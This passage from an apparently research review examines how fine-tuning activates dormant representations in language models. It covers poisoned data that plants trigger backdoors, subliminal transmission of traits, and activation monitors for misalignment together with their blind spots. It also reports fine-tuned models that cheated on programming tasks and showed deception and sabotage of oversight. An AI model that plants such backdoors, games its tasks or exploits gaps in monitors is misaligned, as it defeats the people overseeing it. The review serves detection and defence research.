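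The third row tests whether any further training would have brought out the second behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the model on, for example, a love of cats or eagles instead of owls, or an interest in chemistry instead of quantum physics. The model fully learned these behaviours, but the planted second behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers. In the owl case, the model may have learned this selectivity partly from the documents, because the researchers had specified that those who prefer another animal also prefer another tree. Ducky's specification contained no such rule, but the effect was just as selective.

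The links can also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents that connected the second behaviour to a third, such as recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. After fine-tuning on the first behaviour, the third appeared in 100%, 71% and 64% of answers for the three characters. An AI judge checked all 8,098 documents and found none that described the first and third behaviours together. A developer reading the documents one at a time could therefore miss the connection between the first and third behaviours.

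Most of the links worked in reverse. Fine-tuning on a love of acacia trees produced a love of owls in every answer, and fine-tuning on conquest produced an interest in quantum physics in 97% of answers. But fine-tuning on discouraging friendships never produced the rubber-duck style. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers, which were in an ordinary style, may have taught the model not to use the rubber-duck one.

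### Is the planted behaviour quiet?

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to recruitment. Prompts that told the model it loved owls, without mentioning trees, were enough to bring out the love of acacias. The same prompts did not do this in the model that had not been trained on the documents. The network could therefore already turn one preference into the other before fine-tuning, which suggests that it carried a representation it did not use.

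Steering experiments support the same conclusion. When Hahm and colleagues steered the document-trained model along a difference in average activations for the first behaviour, the second also appeared, though only at some layers and strengths. The table shows the best results from many settings, each with ten answers, so its figures probably overstate the typical effect.

The researchers tested whether steering towards the first behaviour produced the second only because their directions were similar. They removed the part of the first direction that lay along the second, and the second behaviour still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of answers. Later layers therefore seem to activate the second behaviour in response to the first, although a direction computed from averages may miss part of what represents a behaviour.

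These results fit an account in which the documents create an association and fine-tuning on one half of it activates the other. Hahm and colleagues did not measure whether the second direction became more active during fine-tuning or test whether ablating it would remove the behaviour, and they leave the mechanism to future work. Prompting and fine-tuning may also produce the same behaviour in different ways.

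The experiment does show why a test of current behaviour can miss a dormant one. The document-trained model seemed normal when asked about its goals or its favourite tree. A tester could have found the planted behaviour through prompting alone, but only by thinking to tell the model that it loved owls and then ask about trees. Once the researchers knew which behaviour to look for, they could train the model not to show it, and later fine-tuning no longer brought it out.

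### Subliminal learning

The documents about Ducky explicitly describe the behaviour that later appears, whereas in subliminal learning a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a teacher that had been given no preference did not have this effect.

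Putting the same lists in the prompt did not transmit the preference, so the student was not reading a hidden message in them. The effect also generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher differs from the student only by a small change d in its weights. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student reduces its squared error by gradient descent, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

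d·(JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

So imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer Jd and the argument fails. The theorem covers teachers whose weights have been changed by training, whereas the owl teacher only had a different prompt. The theorem also does not show which representations carry the trait.

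Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for those representations in open models and found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a vector added to its activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Adding the student's vector to the original model's activations produced the preference without any training. When they reset the student's activations along that vector to the original model's values, more than half of the preference disappeared.

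Not every animal preference transmits this way. Among 16 animals, the preferences that students of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acquired were mostly the ones that steering could produce in the original model (correlation 0.75). Steering failed completely for four animals, and students did not acquire those preferences either. When the researchers steered teachers along random vectors, the students also learned to reproduce the vectors' effect on the activations, but acquired no recognisable trait.

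This is good evidence that fine-tuning can activate directions the pretrained model carried but did not use. Training on a steered teacher's output seems to move a student's activations along the direction used to steer the teacher. This produces a trait only if moving along that direction would already produce the trait in the original model. The random-vector control shows that learning a direction is not enough to make it produce a trait.

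However, the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt: one group of students chose wolves 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. The system prompt contained the model's name, "Qwen", and for two other animals, applying the LoRA update only at the name's tokens recovered most of the effect. The quiet feature in the two-layer network also depended on its training input.

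### Poisoned data that needs clean data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some "poisoned" training data, meaning data that carries an unwanted trait, has an effect only when combined with harmless data. To make the poisoned data, they told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write number lists for prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. Adding clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The student then answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and still answered everyone else in English.

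Training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the effect. The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. When the poisoned data consisted of obsolete bird names, adding current ones made Qwen3-8B write like someone from the 19th century 72% of the time, up from 8%, again only for Michael. In another experiment, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under one system prompt from 7% to 16%.

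Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, in which the task and the trigger compete for credit. A small example shows the idea. Let the task have strength 3 and the trigger strength 1, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights that connect them to the trait. Every poisoned example contains both, so fitting the data requires

3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. A penalty on large weights favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The task then contributes 0.9 of the trait's strength and the trigger contributes 0.1, so an ordinary conversation that contains only the trigger produces the trait at a strength of 0.1. Adding clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait, also requires 3w₁ = 0. This leaves w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so the trigger alone produces the trait at full strength.

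The regression model accounts for several of the results. When the researchers removed the names from both kinds of data, so that nothing distinguished the poisoned prompts, the German answers disappeared. Unrelated clean data was also less effective or had no effect. But the regression model does not explain why enough poisoned data sometimes worked by itself in a second language model, Gemma-3-4b-it. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the trait in that model, though the effect usually faded later in training. This suggests that subliminal learning is not purely a product of LoRA.

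### Is this recruitment?

The regression model explains which part of the prompt brings out the trait, but not where the trait comes from, and it would work equally well if training had to build the trait from nothing. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier, where clean data increased how often a mark in the corner made the network misread other digits as 7, from 10% to 61%. Training taught the network to associate the mark with an answer it already gave to other images. It had no dormant behaviour to bring out, so homeopathic learning does not depend on recruitment.

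In the language models, the trait probably does come from fine-tuning recruiting representations that the pretrained model already had. Training on a list of bird names cannot teach a model how people wrote in the 19th century, or a list of numbers teach it German. Those abilities must come from pretraining, and fine-tuning only has to activate them when the prompt mentions Michael. The evidence for this is indirect, because Clarke and colleagues did not measure activations or steer the models.

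Under the regression model, the poisoned data alone may also have had more effect than it seemed to. If the student learned to associate German with the task, it might have activated a direction for German whenever it continued a list of numbers, where the output could not reveal it. Measuring that direction on number prompts would test this. If it were active there, the clean data would have moved an existing effect from the task to the trigger instead of creating it.

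### Backdoors that reuse the language heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a planted behaviour uses its own components or those that the model uses for ordinary purposes. The paper studies Gaperon, a family of English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

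The researchers used patching to find the ten attention heads that contributed most to the trigger's effect and the ten that normally contribute most to carrying the language of a text. They compared the two sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance, so the sets shared between three and six heads.

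The triggers therefore rely partly on ordinary language processing. But ablating the shared heads had a clear effect only for German. In the two larger models, ablation had no significant effect on French, perhaps because their training data contained so much French that they can produce it easily without those heads.

A closer study of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model suggests that the reuse is incomplete. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish French from English. In many of the middle and later layers, the probes classified the activations after the trigger as English. Yet replacing the activations at the trigger's last token in any of these layers stopped the switch to French. The feed-forward block in the last layer accounted for about 63% of the effect, by raising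 the logits of French words. A search for French in the middle layers would therefore have missed this backdoor.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the signal. Some latents in the attention and feed-forward outputs identified the trigger almost perfectly, but ablating them rarely stopped the model from switching languages. Latents in the residual stream gave more control. In the best runs, steering along one of them made the model continue 95% of ordinary English prompts in French without the trigger. The French result is what we would expect from a quiet direction, but steering worked much less well for German.

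These backdoors are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. The models learned the triggers during pretraining, perhaps while they were learning French and German, so the overlap does not show that training repurposed heads that already had a settled function. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

### Why planted cases do not show how common this is

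*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also plant a dormant behaviour, by building a model that looks benign until its users fine-tune it. We can't infer from this how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Ordinary training on documents, without any attack, was enough to create the couplings that Hahm and colleagues studied. But the researchers chose the two behaviours, described them together in about a thousand documents for each character, and soon afterwards fine-tuned the model on the behaviour that would reveal the link. In ordinary pretraining, documents about any one character are a tiny share of the text, and other documents may contradict them. Hahm and colleagues have not tested whether couplings form under those conditions. Emergent misalignment may be a natural example, but researchers noticed it because it was striking,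 so it does not show how common such couplings are either.

Planting a behaviour can also change a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. These models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and an AI judge could often distinguish their reasoning from the original model's. Retraining them with DPO reversed much of the damage, and the logit lens tended to get better at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Conclusions about a planted behaviour may therefore depend partly on the method used to plant it. This is less of a concern for the document-trained models, whose scores on two standard tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

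To estimate how common dormant behaviours are, researchers would have to fine-tune ordinary models on many harmless behaviours chosen in advance. They could then count how often the models showed a behaviour they had not been fine-tuned to show, and how often no such behaviour appeared.

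## Can internal measurements predict how fine-tuning will change behaviour

Developers could use internal measurements before training to forecast how a dataset will change a model, during training to detect that behaviour is about to change, and after training to audit the finished model for changes that ordinary tests missed. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at another. An audit, for example, can compare the models from before and after fine-tuning, whereas a forecast has only the starting model and the data.

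### Forecasting from what a probe can read

Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that two quantities predict how much a feature will influence a model's decisions after fine-tuning. One is the feature's extractability, which is roughly how easily a probe can learn to read it from the pretrained model. The other is how much evidence the fine-tuning data contains for using that feature rather than another. For example, if every favourable film review in a dataset is long, a model could learn to classify reviews by sentiment or by length. Adding short favourable reviews would provide evidence for sentiment. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to reinforcement learning. Both results fit Lippl and Lindsey's calculation, in which fine-tuning favours features that pretraining made strong. But an easily extracted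 feature may already affect the pretrained model's output, so these results do not show that fine-tuning puts unused features to use.

Yang and Park tried to forecast which of their 278 city models would generalise after fine-tuning on the angle task. They ran each pretrained model on new angle questions, up to the equals sign where the answer should begin, fitted a linear probe for the correct angle, and ranked the models by how well the probe worked. After fine-tuning, only 15 models scored at least 0.30 on the test that mixed regions, and 7 of those had ranked in the top tenth (27 models).

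Precision is the share of selected models that are good, here 7/27. Recall is the share of good models that are selected, here 7/15.

| How to select 27 models | Good models found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe results | 7 | 26% | 47% |
| Lowest pretraining loss | 2 | 7% | 13% |
| At random (expected) | 1.5 | 5% | 10% |

The probe is clearly better than chance, but it misses 8 of the 15 good models, and 20 of the 27 models it selects are wrong. Its advantage over the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in precision runs from −4 to 41 percentage points.

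Of these forecasts, this one comes closest to using an inert representation. Before fine-tuning, every model performed at chance on the angle task, so the information the probe read was not producing correct answers. The models may still have used it for the tasks they had learned in pretraining. Yang and Park did not test this by steering along the probe's directions.

The probe's results correlated with generalisation at 0.32 after ordinary fine-tuning, and at 0.64 when a penalty slowed changes to the activations. This difference makes sense, because a measurement of the base model's representation becomes less relevant once fine-tuning reshapes that representation. A short trial run avoids part of this problem. After 4% of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the training task had already begun to separate the models that would generalise from those that would not.

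### Forecasting from the training data

A developer usually has one model and wants to know what a particular dataset will do to it. *Persona Vectors* (2025), from Anthropic, represents character traits as vectors, each computed as the difference between average activations. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) states that these vectors can help monitor, predict and reduce the changes in character that fine-tuning causes. To screen a dataset, a developer runs its examples through the model before training and measures how far the activations lie along a trait's vector. Examples that lie unusually far towards malice, for instance, would deserve a closer look. The method can only cover traits that already have a vector.

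Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict the effects of fine-tuning without choosing a trait in advance. They average the activations at the last token of each training example, add a multiple of this average to the model's activations before fine-tuning, and ask the model questions. Its answers are their prediction of what it would say after fine-tuning. They tested this on data that transmit preferences through apparently unrelated text, as in subliminal learning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B gave the answer that each dataset was meant to encourage.

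| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The one for Reagan is in the right direction but far too small, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of steering strengths and took the best result as the prediction, so the close matches are weaker evidence than they appear. A developer who did not know the outcome would have no obvious way to choose the strength.

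Like any forecast based on steering the starting model, this one could show what happens if training activates a direction that is usually inactive but can already affect behaviour. It could not show what happens if training connects a direction that previously had no effect on behaviour.

Even a relevant direction may add little to simpler measurements. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tried to predict which answers DPO would change when it trained models to rely more on the information in their prompts. The base model's log-probabilities ranked an answer that changed above one that did not in 72% of comparisons. Projection onto a direction from the base model did so in 64%, and adding it to the log-probabilities made almost no difference. DPO was apparently most likely to change an answer when the base model had already come close to giving the new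 one. The size of the weight update was no better at predicting changes in behaviour. It was larger in both supervised control runs than in either DPO run, although it had a positive but statistically uncertain correlation with the change in behaviour.

A forecaster can also predict these changes without using activations. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a particular problem, such as sycophancy or deception. In the paper's best method, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the problem emerged in other training runs and how often the target model already shows it. On stronger models and new datasets, this method ranked a case where the problem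 emerged above one where it did not about 80% of the time, compared with 48 to 65% for language models that made the forecast directly.

The problem emerged in about 22% of the test cases. Always forecasting 22% would give an average squared error of 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78). The method's error was 0.134, a modest improvement. The benchmark also uses multiple-choice questions to measure problems, and it was unclear whether models behaved better in open conversation when Chen and colleagues used the same ratings to filter real training data.

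They did not test an activation-based forecaster on the same cases, so the result doesn't show that reading the text is better. Reading the text should also fail in some cases, such as the coupled characters that Hahm and colleagues planted. The fine-tuning data mentioned only a love of owls, and the link to acacia trees was in the model, so a forecaster would have to examine the model to predict that change.

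### A latent that rises before misalignment is measurable

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal signal that appears even when behavioural tests detect no misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. When 5% of the answers were bad, in either health or code, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active than before fine-tuning, but measured misalignment was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only in mixtures with a much larger share of bad answers.

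A quiet direction could easily produce this pattern. Extra activity along it gradually raises the probability of malicious answers, but a test that samples a limited number of answers detects none until they become common enough. The latent rose at a lower share of bad data than the misalignment did, but each mixture was a separate training run, so the experiment does not show that the latent would have risen before the misalignment during the 25% run.

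It is also unclear whether the 5% signal should count as a correct warning. The models might have been misaligned on prompts outside the 44 in the test, or they might have been harmless. In a related case, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had raised activity along the latent, and other tests did find more deception and sabotage of oversight.

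The researchers knew which latent to watch because they had already studied misaligned models. To test how much this mattered, they ranked all 2.1 million latents by how much their activation increased on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. Someone could have found them by interpreting each of those 100, but would then have had to guess which behaviour to test by steering.

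### Monitoring seven traits during training

Nghiem and colleagues tested a warning system on whole training runs. They used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from system prompts that encourage or discourage each trait. They chose the layer partly by how strongly steering along the directions changed the model's text.

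Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations h, and calculated the movement along each trait direction d:

Δs = (h_now − h_start) · d.

A regression model converted the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. Each language model had its own regression, fitted on four datasets and tested on three others. The actual rate was above 6% for 217 of the 468 test checkpoints.

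| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Latents of an SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of directions mattered. The monitor also distinguished training on harmful advice about extreme sports from training on harmless answers to the same questions, even though the harmless training moved the activations up to 72% as far.

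Despite these results, the system gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards. The median lead was zero steps. The system would mainly be useful for replacing frequent behavioural tests, which take more resources.

The monitor also transferred unevenly to models outside the calibration set. It worked well on Phi-4 14B but missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 2.5 14B. A simpler linear regression missed 34.5% of those Qwen checkpoints, and the main version missed 16.4% after the researchers recalibrated it on Qwen's own training runs. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning in the original models raised the miss rate to about 22%, and the monitor failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. A developer would therefore need examples of dangerous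 training runs on a similar model before relying on the monitor.

### Readable without becoming causal

If a representation usually becomes readable before it affects the output, developers might detect it with a probe and have time to prepare. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, argues for this order based on tests of six Pythia models, each at eight points in pretraining. The experiment did not involve fine-tuning. At each point, Xun trained a probe to read the answer to simple tasks, then steered the model along the probe's direction and compared the effect with steering along random directions.

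The probes were almost perfect from the earliest checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, it made the right answer less likely. The only helpful effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. With 48 tests at this threshold, we would expect about two apparent effects by chance.

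A probe can read these representations, but for most of them, steering along the probe's direction never starts to affect the output. The evidence does not establish that being readable is a stage on the way to being used. In the largest model, the output's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.52 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. The model had evidently learned to use the relevant information, but steering along the probe's direction still had no clear effect by the end, so monitoring that direction for signs of use would have missed the change.

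The probes that were near-perfect at such an early stage may also have picked up something simple about the wording of the tasks. A replication in two OLMo-2 models found the same general pattern, but weaker, and Xun's preregistered rules classify that result as weak support.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

Auditing has the most encouraging results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. Fine-tuning had taught each model false facts, harmful advice, a preference for cats or a word game. The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five token positions.

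These differences revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, a method that translates activations into words produced terms such as "Culinary". Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made that model write text resembling its training data. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

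To find out why the traces arise, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference δ with the original model's:

h_new = P h_base + (I − P)h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ/|δ|².

This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them. When every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking reduces the loss, and nothing in the data penalises the model for applying it everywhere.

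Mixing in unrelated data changes this. Suppose the narrow data favour a constant push c of 1, the unrelated data favour 0, and the narrow data make up a share p of the mixture. Training then minimises

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which gives c = p. With one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones, the push falls only to 0.91. The real traces weakened far more than that, and in one Llama model they fell to the level of the controls. This is probably because the model does not have to use the same push on every input. Once the data include other subjects, it can learn to activate baking only when the text is about baking, which leaves little trace on unrelated text. Some of the fall in Llama also came from learning the false facts less well.

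When the narrow training data was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Broad chat training also left little or no trace. A clear trace is therefore useful evidence of how a model was fine-tuned, but the absence of one does not show that the fine-tuning was harmless.

### Matching a reference model's activations

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for behaviours that appear only on rare prompts. They take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then score new prompts by the remaining distance between the two models, summed over layers:

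s(x) = Σ |h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)|.

The reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary computation, but it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour because ordinary prompts rarely trigger it. Prompts on or near the trigger should therefore have high scores. One suspect model quoted Voldemort to users who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a version of the score based on cosine similarity, its trigger prompts were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses were only 3.7 above. For a model whose trigger was a literal deployment marker, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1.

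An auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but the test prompts must include something close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts that a language model wrote for broad coverage. They also added a few groups close to the trigger themselves, because they would expect any large collection to include such prompts.

The method can detect unusual activity that some prompt already causes. It would not flag an inert direction whose activity the reference had learned to match, even if later training could easily connect that direction to harmful behaviour. It may also flag harmless differences, because the score includes activation changes that don't affect the output.

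### What monitoring inert directions would require

One proposal is to identify directions that are inert in the base model and treat any change in them during fine-tuning as a warning. Monitoring only their activity could miss a new connection to later layers, as a diff-SAE can. To detect such a connection, a monitor would have to steer along each direction at every checkpoint, or recalculate the output's sensitivity to it, using the same prompts each time.

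Sensitivity can also change without recruitment, for example when fine-tuning makes a model more confident. Comparing each direction with similar ones would help correct for this, but some false alarms would remain, and their number depends on how many directions are monitored.

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, suppose 4,000 directions are inert on the test prompts and fine-tuning recruits five of them. A monitor that detects 90% of recruited directions and wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce, on average,

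5 × 0.90 = 4.5 correct alarms and 3,995 × 0.02 ≈ 80 false ones.

Only about 5% of the alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Even at that rate, a run with no recruitment would produce four false alarms on average. If the errors were independent, 98% of such runs would produce at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.98.

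Rare events cause the same problem for a single alarm that covers the whole model. The table applies the trait monitor's error rates to 10,000 checkpoints.

| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (as in the test) | 4,517 | 108 | 98% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

A 5% chance of a real problem may justify further tests if they require few resources, but it would not justify stopping a training run. Watching a short list of directions with known harmful effects reduces false alarms, though such directions are still slightly active.

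### Has anyone monitored inert directions?

No study reviewed here selected directions because they were inert, followed them through fine-tuning, and tested whether changes in them predicted new behaviour. OpenAI's toxic persona latent could produce malicious answers before the harmful fine-tuning. The trait monitor used directions from a layer where steering had a strong effect. Ward and colleagues compared the backtracking direction before and after reasoning training, but they found it by studying a behaviour that had already appeared.

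*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closer, because it does not select directions for a known effect. It measures how strongly the starting model's activations on each test prompt lie along 150 randomly chosen directions, then trains a regression on these measurements to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning. Some of the directions may be inert, but the method does not test for this or track their effect during training. The random directions in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison were probably close to inert in most contexts, and they were much less useful as warnings than the trait directions. But that comparison measured activity along the directions, not their effect, so it could not have detected a new connection. Xun repeatedly measured the effect of readable directions, but only during pretraining.

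### An experiment that would test the proposal

Researchers could train a small model to represent some property along a direction v, while penalising any effect of v on the next-token probabilities across a wide range of prompts. They would then know that v is inert before fine-tuning. They would train a second model the same way, but without the property, and fine-tune both on a new task for which the property is useful. If the first model learned faster or generalised better, and steering along v gradually began to affect its answers, that would be direct evidence that fine-tuning had put v to use.

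The two-layer network suggests a way to predict, before training, which inert features training will start to connect, using the average product of each feature's activity and the error. Suppose the errors on four examples are 1, 1, −1 and −1. An inert feature with activities 1, 1, −1 and −1 has an average product of 1, so training starts to connect it. A feature with activities 1, −1, 1 and −1 is just as active, but its average product is 0, so training initially leaves it unconnected. Researchers could calculate a similar score for many inert directions in a language model, but it would be only a rough guide because a new connection may pass through several layers.

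The next stage would use ordinary language models and many fine-tuning datasets chosen in advance, most of them harmless. Before each run, the researchers would record their forecasts and classify directions as inert, quiet or already in use. At fixed checkpoints during the run, they would steer the model along all three kinds of direction and along random ones. They would use separate behavioural tests to check whether the effect of steering along the inert directions grew before the model's behaviour changed.

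The measurements would be useful only if they improved on forecasts made from the training data, the base model's log-probabilities and a short trial run alone. The researchers should also repeat some fine-tuning runs while preventing the direction v from gaining any influence on the output. If the behaviour still appeared, v might still help predict it, but fine-tuning would not have needed to use v to produce it.

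Measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate would require many runs. If it raised no false alarms in 300 harmless runs, researchers could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1%. With a 1% rate and one dangerous run in every 1,000, about ten of every eleven alarms would still be false.
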